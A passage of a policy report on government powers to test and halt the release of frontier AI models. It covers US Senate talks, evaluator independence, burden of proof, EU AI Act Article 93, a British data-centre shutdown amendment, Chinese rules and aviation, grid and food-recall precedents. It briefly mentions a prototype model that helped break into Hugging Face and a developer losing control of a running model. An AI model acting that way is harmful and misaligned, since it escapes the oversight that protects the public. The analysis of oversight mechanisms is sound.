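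Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda, and any bill still pending will lapse. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes a light-touch approach and wants independent testing. A Democratic majority would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

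### Who should run the tests

Stan calls this the main dispute in the Senate talks. Klobuchar said any deal must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", and the Hugging Face breach supports their claim. OpenAI let its test continue after the first alert. An outside evaluator might have done the same, but would have had less reason to. Developers know their models best, and no serious proposal would stop them from running their own tests.

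Some proposals rely on private evaluators as a compromise. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed through CAISI, to check their compliance twice a year (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). California has enacted a law under which a state agency will designate similar organisations to assess new frontier models, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). In July the White House was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

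Private evaluators, like financial auditors, have clients who can take their business elsewhere. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. A shared industry fund could pay evaluators so that none depended on a single client. Random assignment is probably more important, because an evaluator paid from a shared fund may still be lenient with a company that can choose another evaluator next year.

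Government testers don't depend on developers for business and can see classified intelligence about attackers, but they lack capacity. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job, Lau and colleagues report. Among agencies, the NSA has the strongest hacking expertise, but it may want to use the models it reviews and does most of its work in secret. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with her own AI bill, wants the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety so that the public can see the work.

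Congress could have private evaluators examine each company's safeguards throughout the year and government specialists test for dangers that can only be assessed with classified knowledge. The law would still have to specify whose finding counts when they disagree. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's proposed safeguards, the agency could not act on its own assessment, so a warning from CAISI might not be enough to block a model that a private evaluator had approved.

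### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who receives a finished model for 30 days learns little about how the company uses it. Someone working inside the company can watch the model during training, read incident reports and check whether staff respond to alerts. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

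Embedded evaluators could inform a release decision by reporting on internal deployment, which most of the bills barely address, and on whether a company's public account of its risks matches its private data. METR has already made that comparison for Anthropic, and said in its November review that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its own research.

The companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. In METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may justify keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from an agency that has to decide whether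 a model is safe to release.

Anthropic's framework would have the agency review system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reports, but does not clearly entitle it to the unredacted versions. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and could publicly criticise the redactions, but could not disclose confidential information. A law could require that the agency receive the full evidence under the same secrecy rules. It could also forbid a company from releasing a model while asking an evaluator to delay a report on that model.

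Embedded evaluators also currently work under voluntary agreements, which a company could decline to renew if it found an evaluator troublesome. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations wrote that such commitments extend only as far as companies allow. They called for mandatory independent audits, including before internal deployment, and for safety standards set by the government.

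### The burden of proof

Tests rarely show for certain whether a model is dangerous. Proposals to block a release therefore need a rule for doubtful cases, but most lack one.

Suppose that *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* is the loss from releasing it if it is, and *D* is the cost of holding it back if it is safe. Blocking is then the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

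If a wrongful release would do 20 times as much damage as a wrongful delay, the government should block the model whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The usual standard in civil cases, "more likely than not", would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

The calculation also suggests that the standard of evidence should rise the longer a model is held back. Holding back a safe model for three days does little harm, so weak evidence can justify it. Six months does much more harm, especially if defenders are waiting for the model, so the government should need much better evidence by then. It should also be able to get that evidence, since it will have had time for more tests.

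Moving the burden of proof from the government to the developer changes the outcome only when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In other cases the standard of proof matters more. If evaluators put the chance of danger at 20%, the model could be released whether the government had to show that it was probably dangerous or the developer had to show that it was probably safe.

Anthropic's wording solves part of this problem. The standard would be whether a model poses a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, and a 20% chance would surely count. The developer would also have to produce the evidence, since withholding a report or denying an evaluator access would itself be a violation. This is sensible, because only the developer can supply the model and its test results.

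But a release could be blocked only if someone had "found" a significant risk. An evaluator with plenty of time and full access might conclude that it can't tell whether the model is dangerous, and the developer could then go ahead. Congress could allow a short delay in such cases for a second evaluator to run the tests that the first one thought were missing.

The Senate negotiators considered putting more of the burden on developers by letting the commerce secretary ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). A company could prove this more easily than it could prove that its model was safe. The approach could also fit better with the First Amendment. If courts treated a release as speech, they might follow *Freedman* and make the government justify blocking it,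 but a rule about testing and security would raise that problem less directly.

### Arguments against a release block

A block could hurt defenders by keeping a useful model from them. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving anyone outside the developer access, so a programme like Project Glasswing would count. If defenders also had to wait the AI Safety Board's 45 days, they would lose between a fifth and two-fifths of the four-to-seven-month lead that AISI estimated. Exempting vetted defenders from the block, unless the model is too dangerous even for them, would solve this. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 showed that the government can test a model while selected customers use it.

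The effect on competition is harder to predict. Testing and legal advice take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of Google's. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that limits on open-weight models would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheaper models. According to Newsweek, Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, said technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them.

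High thresholds avoid most of that cost. Under Anthropic's framework, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no new duties, but it could also release a dangerous model without testing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that testing should be mandatory for all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, which is broader than his company's framework. The framework does suggest that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A better rule might require a cheap first test for any model above a certain capability and reserve expensive reviews for those that fail it.

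Political misuse is a more serious worry, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. An administration could block a critic's model for weeks before a court intervened, and the field moves so fast that the company could lose its lead in that time. Supporters of a law can point out that officials already interfere with releases without one. Hawley said he was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it". A statute that required equal treatment, written reasons and a quick hearing would give companies more protection than they had in June. A vague statute, such as one that let the government block any model it considered "unsafe", would give them less, because officials would no longer have to rely on a strained reading of an old law.

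States could lose the most from a bad compromise. California and New York already require large developers to publish information about their safety practices, and Illinois passed its own safety law in July. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a House bill from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would block state rules on AI development for three years. Companies prefer one national standard because following dozens is expensive.

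How much the public would lose by giving up state laws depends on what the federal law contains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the House draft from June includes many of the same safety provisions as the state laws, with some important changes, such as different penalties. The public would lose little if one national version replaced similar state rules. But negotiators could also give up state laws in exchange for a power to block releases, then weaken that power until it could no longer stop any. Anthropic, Cantwell and the groups that signed the September letter oppose giving up state laws for weaker federal rules. Anthropic would let Congress override state rules only on the specific safety functions that a strong federal law takes over.

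## Halt powers in the European Union, Britain and China

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU, while Congress was still debating whether the US government should be able to take an AI model off the market. British ministers declined to back a shutdown power in June 2026, but by September they were exploring new powers over dangerous AI systems. Chinese officials can already suspend a public AI service that breaks their rules, and the government now lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its emergency planning. Depending on the country, officials may act on the sale of a model, the building it runs in or the service people use.

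### The EU's path from alert to recall

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products built on them. National authorities supervise most products, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure Anthropic proposes for the United States.

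The Commission can go from a warning to a halt in four steps:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level.
2. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to check whether the developer is following the rules.
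3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include the source code.
4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

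The Commission can start without an alert, and it may be able to order a withdrawal without finishing an evaluation, though no court has settled the point. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. A Commission lawyer could therefore argue that a serious incident is enough evidence. The developer could reply that the harshest measure should not require less proof than a milder one.

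Article 93 calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about 11 days of revenue, or about 55 days of EU sales for a company that makes a fifth of its sales there. If such a company defied an order for longer than that and the Commission fined it only once, its EU sales over that time could exceed the fine, though it would also risk its future in a very large market.

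Under Article 93, if a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Anthropic also made promises in June to get its models back, but most of them concerned future models. Article 93 commitments have to address a systemic risk, which gives officials less room to ask for unrelated concessions.

### Hearings and appeals

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the developer how to challenge it. Before acting, the Commission must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then let the developer respond as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

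A developer that received a letter like the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic would have a good argument that the letter broke these rules, because it contained no facts about what the models had done. The AI Kill Switch Act would also give companies less protection than Article 94 does, since DHS would not have to show its evidence.

The developer can sue in the EU's General Court within two months, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Customers would find it harder to sue, because EU law generally requires them to show that a decision addressed to someone else concerns them directly and individually. A European company in the position of Legion LegalTech, the software company that challenged the June order, might not get a hearing.

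Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction and no procedure for lifting one. A developer could ask the Commission to reconsider, but the Act does not specify what the developer would have to prove.

### When the EU powers began and how fast they could work

The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to investigate, restrict and fine began. That was seven weeks after the United States halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

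The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left that timetable in place. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. One of those rules, which Perez singles out, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, but it doesn't give officials the power to order them to do so.

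The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model under Article 93 so far. How quickly it could do so is therefore a matter of estimation, since the Act sets no deadlines for most of the steps. Suppose the Commission gave a developer two weeks to hand over documents, tested the model for 30 days (the period allowed for government access under the US voluntary scheme) and then gave the developer the minimum 10 working days to respond:

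14 + 30 + 14 = 58 days

The model would stay on sale during those two months unless the developer agreed to withdraw it. The Commission might act within days if it relied on an incident report and treated the case as urgent, but this would depend on the disputed reading of Article 93 and on an exception to the right to be heard.

Early reports from developers would save some of that time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese rules. It reports that a signatory has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Kill Switch Act would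 allow 15 days for both.

The code also asks developers to define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might reach it. If the estimates are accurate, the AI Office could prepare its tests before such a model exists.

### Models run outside the EU

Most leading models run on American servers, but the AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore cannot avoid an order by keeping their servers in the United States.

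The order would cover only the EU market, so a developer could comply by refusing customers with European addresses and internet connections while serving everyone else. This is much easier than sorting users by nationality, which Commerce's June order required.

Italy's data protection authority issued such an order at the end of March 2023, telling OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, and restored the service about four weeks later after changing its privacy practices. The regulator had no power over American servers, but OpenAI complied quickly because it wanted Italian customers.

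That kind of restriction works well if the danger is to the model's own users, as it was in Italy, but it is much weaker against hacking. A criminal abroad could keep using the model to attack a hospital in Milan while the hospital's security team lost access. The Commission could reduce the damage by exempting vetted defenders. Article 93 seems flexible enough to allow this because it lets the Commission restrict a model without withdrawing it completely.

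The Commission's power over internal deployment is unclear. A non-binding recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, says that under certain conditions the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. It also says that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. A case involving a prototype like the one that helped break into Hugging Face would test which statement matters more. But if the developer had never put the prototype on the EU market, the Commission would have trouble showing that the Act applied to it.

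The EU articles also do little for defenders who want early access. The Commission can access a model to evaluate it, but none of these provisions lets it share that access with power companies or banks so they can look for flaws in their own software.

### Britain's proposal to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed acting on the computers instead, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and brings large data centres under them. The campaign group ControlAI helped to propose the amendment, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors by 3 June 2026, including two Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

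The amendment, known as new clause 12, would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- that something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- that an AI system available to many people in Britain, or to essential services, had caused or contributed to the problem;
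- that the problem was reasonably likely to lead to a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life.

This trigger is narrower than Sobel described. In a Commons debate on 2 June, reported in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he said the power would also apply when there was enough evidence that things "will go wrong", and that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. The amendment's text would let a minister act before a catastrophe, but only after a network had been compromised. A model still in development would meet the second condition only if its developer had already made it available to enough people or to essential services.

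The amendment would have required more preparation for a shutdown than the American bill. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency drills. Under the full text, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an operator would also have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening, a requirement with no equivalent in the Kill Switch Act.

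The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Sobel told MPs that any operator receiving an order would have an immediate right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel it and award compensation. The text, however, attaches that right to a separate set of enforcement powers, which officials could use if they suspected an operator of breaking rules such as those on equipment and drills. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order might have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful and does not normally award compensation.

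The text also does not expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order, though it does make it an offence to break the rules on preparation. Ministers might have filled this gap in the detailed regulations, which the amendment left them to write.

### What a data centre order could stop

Shutting down a data centre, unlike ordering a developer to act, does not require the developer's cooperation, and an official can check that the power is off without understanding the model. If a company refused to stop a dangerous system running in London, or could no longer control it, the data centre's operator could cut the electricity.

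But a large data centre serves many customers, and cutting its power could take hospitals and banks offline along with the model. The amendment allowed for an order against a single AI system, which would do less damage. However, many data centre operators only rent out space and electricity, and may not know which customers' machines are running a particular model. A minister would often still need the developer's help or have to accept a much wider shutdown.

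The power would also have been of little use against most of today's leading models, which run mainly in the United States. A British shutdown would not stop a copy running in Virginia, and a provider with servers in several countries could switch its British customers to one abroad within minutes. Kill switches would therefore give Britain control only over risks from AI that runs in the country, although Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supported the amendment, argued that they would give it "sovereign control" over the worst risks from AI.

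Britain also has an older emergency power, which Sobel cited as a precedent. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, and these could probably cover a data centre. Ministers must first conclude that existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use the Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Act is a credible last resort once a disaster is under way, but a poor basis for the drills and equipment needed for a quick shutdown.

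### The British government's answer

The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. Sobel said he would not push it to a vote, according to the official record of Parliament, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons passed the Bill without the amendment the same day.

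Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the Bill already gave the government a suitable power. If a threat to a regulated company's network puts national security at risk, a minister can give that company directions. Narayan said the directions could require the company "to cease using and isolate an AI model". Narayan agreed to meet Sobel and Ward to discuss the matter further.

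This answers only part of Sobel's concern. Ordering a power company to disconnect a model protects the company if the model goes wrong inside its network, but not if an attacker uses the same model from outside. The model would also remain available to every business that the Bill does not regulate, including the large retailers and car makers hit by the recent cyberattacks that MPs discussed for much of the debate.

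In September the government proposed a broader version of the same approach in amendments that Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). The amendments would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product if it might threaten national security. A direction could ban a product, require its removal or order changes to it, whether the supplier was British or foreign.

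The proposal does not mention AI, but a hosted American model would easily fit the description. Narayan's original power depends on a threat to the user's network, whereas this one would let a minister judge the risk created by a supplier's product. Ministers would have to find the direction necessary and proportionate and, where practicable, consult the user and the supplier first. If national security required it, they could skip the consultation, withhold their reasons and forbid the company to reveal the direction.

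The amendments would give Parliament some oversight by requiring a public notice of each direction and an annual report, though ministers could leave sensitive material out of the notice. The government told MPs in February that it would, by default, lay before Parliament copies of directions made under the Bill's original power, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

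Review by judges was still in dispute. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal on the merits of a penalty or of a finding that they had broken a direction, with special procedures for secret evidence. The Lords Constitution Committee had recommended such an appeal. A company could appeal only after the government had accused it of disobeying, so a company that complied would still need judicial review to challenge the direction.

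The Lords held committee sittings on the bill on 1 and 3 September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). By then the government was also considering something closer to what Sobel wanted. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. If those powers covered access by the public and not just by essential services, Britain would have a power more like the Commission's.

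Another MP, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 as evidence that Britain depends too heavily on American providers. Such dependence is a reason Britain might want more than a power to halt deployment.

### China's emergency framework

China has approached the problem through its disaster-response system. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and rebuilding. Officials have used this sequence for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks. It covers more than most halt proposals because it starts before the warning and continues after the danger has passed.

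The government began to apply it to AI in 2025. In February, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that call for public monitoring and prevention. In April, President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" in AI. Neither the plan nor Xi's political instruction created a specific power to halt a model, although officials have strong reasons to act on an instruction from Xi.

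In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that turn the four phases into a procedure for companies offering generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and into four levels of severity. Companies should prepare before an emergency, monitor what goes into and comes out of their models, act quickly and review their own performance afterwards. These guidelines are advice, and much of what foreigners describe as Chinese AI regulation has the same status:

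| Document | Status | Relevance to stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Law in force | Lets officials restrict facilities and business activities that could make an emergency worse |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025 | Law in force | Includes new provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding regulation | Requires assessments before release and allows officials to suspend a service |
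| TC260 emergency guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | Describes how companies should respond to incidents |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Suggests "red lines" that would restrict development or release |
| Frontier safety policies | Proposal by Zhang and colleagues | Would make developers commit to safety measures in advance |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote the voluntary framework in the table. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, including hacking and loss of control. A developer that follows the framework might have to stop work on a model that crosses a red line, or keep it from the public.

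Zhang and colleagues want the government to make something similar compulsory by requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and publish what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare the proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, because it concentrates on the first two phases of the emergency law. It would therefore help officials notice a dangerous model but add little to their power to stop one.

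### What Chinese officials can already order

The most useful existing power comes from the rules on generative AI that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued with other agencies in 2023. Before releasing a model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must register it and pass a security assessment. In effect, regulators can block the release of these services.

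Officials can order a company to suspend a service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious. They can also have network operators block a foreign service that does not comply. Companies must stop illegal output when they find it and restrict or cut off users who break the law. The regulator can therefore respond without turning off a model, for example through changes to the model or limits on particular accounts.

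Officials could go further in a declared emergency. The Emergency Response Law allows them to close or restrict premises, which could include a data centre, and to suspend business activity that might worsen the harm. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary limits on communications in an affected area. These powers are broad enough to stop almost any service in China, but cutting off a city's internet to contain one model would itself cause enormous damage.

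The 2023 rules are much less suited to finding a model that is good at hacking. The assessments check whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. A model that refuses to discuss forbidden political subjects could pass and still help an amateur attack a power grid.

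This appears to be changing. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported on tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Qwen. It rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code. American officials had a similar concern in June 2026.

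The rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company develops and uses internally. An order to suspend Z.ai's chatbot would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 already downloaded abroad.

A Chinese company can in principle challenge a suspension through an administrative appeal or in court. But Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a company that needs the regulator's permission to launch its next model has little reason to sue.

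### The model, the building or the service

| Power | What officials can stop | Who decides | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | The supply of a model in the EU | European Commission | In force since August |
| Sobel's amendment | A data centre, or an AI system running in one | British minister | Not put to a vote |
| Directions under the British Bill | The use of a product by essential services | British minister | Before the Lords in September |
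| Chinese rules on generative AI | A public AI service in mainland China | Internet regulator and other agencies | In force since 2023 |

None of these powers would stop a dangerous model everywhere, and the best choice depends on where the model runs and who is in danger. Suppose a model hosted in Virginia could shut down power stations, and criminals outside the EU, Britain and China had begun to use it. The Commission could take the model off the EU market, Britain could tell its power companies to disconnect it, and China could block it, but the criminals would still have access. Only the provider could cut them off, and only the US government could readily force it to do so.

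If the model were instead making dangerous mistakes while managing European power stations, a local order would work much better. The Commission could restrict the model, and a British minister could tell operators to remove it, even if the US government objected. The British approach has an advantage over a general withdrawal because it would protect the grid while leaving the model available to security teams and other users.

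If the developer lost control of the model while it was running in a London data centre, cutting the power might be the only quick option. Neither the Commission nor an order to the model's customers could substitute for that. Sobel had this situation in mind, and the directions Narayan described in reply would do little unless the data centre operator had the equipment and practice to carry them out.

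Governments outside the United States could also ask the US government for help, but they have no agreed way to do so. A British official with evidence that an American model was helping to attack hospitals would have to persuade the company or the US government to act. In June the United States did not exempt even Britain's testers from its order, so allies may want to negotiate such arrangements before they need them.

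## Emergency halts in aviation, electricity and food safety

American officials can already ground an aircraft, take control of parts of the electricity grid or pull food off the shelves within hours or days. These emergency powers are a closer precedent for an order halting an AI model's deployment than the approval process for new planes and drugs, which some AI licensing proposals copy. Congress let officials act before they had all the facts, but limited each power differently.

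### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Under 49 U.S.C. § 46105, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order immediately, with or without notice, if he or she believes an air safety emergency requires it. The agency must then begin a formal proceeding about the emergency at once and, when practicable, give it priority.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same model crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

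China grounded its fleet the next day, noting that both planes were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA issued its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) the same day, telling foreign regulators that it was supporting the investigation. On 12 March it said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. By the time it did ground them, dozens of countries had already acted, including Canada and the members of the European Union, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

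The other regulators grounded the plane before the FAA mainly because they accepted weaker evidence. China considered two similar crashes of a new model in under five months enough, and the EU's regulator called its ban a precaution. The FAA wanted data connecting the crashes. The other regulators may also have found it easier to ground a plane that another country had built and certified.

On 13 March, the FAA received evidence from the wreckage of how the Ethiopian plane was configured just after take-off, along with better satellite tracking of its path. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites similarities to the Lion Air crash and "the possibility of a shared cause", though the FAA did not claim to know what the cause was.

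President Trump announced the grounding himself (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). The FAA's statement followed shortly afterwards, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. The FAA published its findings and legal basis, so outsiders could judge whether the evidence supported the decision, even though the order of events could make it look political.

The order was broad but had exceptions. Planes already in the air could finish their flights. Airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair, and Boeing could apply to fly test aircraft while it worked on a new design. Commerce made no similar exception for Anthropic's foreign engineers in June 2026.

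An airline that ignored the grounding order risked losing its operating certificate, which would have cost it far more than a fine. Anyone with "a substantial interest" in the order could challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days, so an airline could sue without waiting for Boeing. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, gives a right of appeal only to the company that receives an order.

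The grounding had no set end date and lasted 616 days, until the FAA decided that the emergency no longer required it. Although the FAA had a duty to begin a proceeding immediately, it did not propose its corrective rule until 6 August 2020, almost 17 months after the crash in Ethiopia. Much of that time went into redesigning and testing the automated flight control system that had pushed the noses of both planes down. The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the system.

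By November 2020 the FAA had established that the two crashes had a common cause. It approved Boeing's new design on 17 November and, after considering public comments, issued a final rule the next day that required owners to fix existing planes before flying them again. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2020) lifted the grounding immediately for newly certified and foreign-registered planes, and two days later for the existing American fleet, when the new rule took effect. Airlines also had to train their pilots and carry out maintenance. The emergency order ended because a permanent rule had replaced it, and the conditions for flying the planes again were public.

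### Fifteen-day orders for the electricity grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in December 2015. The section, codified in *Title 16—Conservation § 824o–1* of the U.S. Code, requires the president to first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. Such an emergency exists when a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack is seriously harming the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or imminently threatens to. The president must promptly explain the finding to Congress.

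The energy secretary can then order any emergency measures he or she considers necessary, without notice or a hearing. The orders can apply to owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment. The secretary could probably tell a power company to disconnect an AI system from its network, but could not normally order the system's developer to shut it down everywhere. Where practicable, the government must give key staff at the affected companies temporary access to classified information about the emergency, so that they don't have to rely on an official's word alone.

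An order expires after 15 days at most. The secretary can renew it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the president states in writing, for each renewal, that the emergency continues or the measure is still necessary. An order would need 41 renewals to last as long as the 737 MAX grounding.

No president appears to have used section 215A, but the use of an older power in the same act shows how renewals can weaken a time limit. Section 202(c) lets the Energy Department order power plants to run in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes two coal-fired units in Virginia that operated under repeatedly renewed orders from 16 June 2017 to 8 March 2019. That period lasted 630 days, two weeks longer than the MAX grounding, which had no time limit.

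Renewed orders can also be expensive. In 2025, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open. Keeping it open had cost $135 million by the following February, according to news reports cited in *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026). Orders under Section 215A are harder to renew because the president must personally sign each finding. This makes the president accountable for a long emergency, but a president can still choose to prolong one.

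A company can ask the energy secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary may suspend it in the meantime. Under the eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), the company can also petition at any time to end the order, but it must show that the emergency is over and that enough of the required protective work is complete. Going to court takes longer because the company must first request a rehearing. The department has 30 days to respond, twice the length of the original order, so a short order can expire before a court reviews it.

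Section 215A is unusual in letting companies recover some of the cost of obeying an order. If a company prudently spends a substantial amount to comply and cannot reasonably recover it through its normal prices, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must create another way for it to do so. Where the order protects the power supply of a critical military site, the site pays the full extra cost. The law also shields companies from Federal Power Act penalties for breaking other grid rules to comply, unless they were grossly negligent.

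This way of covering costs would be hard to copy for AI. Regulators can spread a utility's costs across millions of electricity bills, but an AI developer has no regulated prices and its customers can leave. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should compensate a developer for a halt, and whether that should depend on who was at fault.

### Food recalls and the two-day hearing

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to order most food recalls in January 2011. Under 21 U.S.C. § 350l, it can order a recall only if there is a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated, such as by contamination, or lacks a required allergen warning, and that the food will cause serious harm or death. Infant formula has separate rules.

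The procedure has four steps:

1. The FDA gives the company a chance to stop distribution and recall the food voluntarily.
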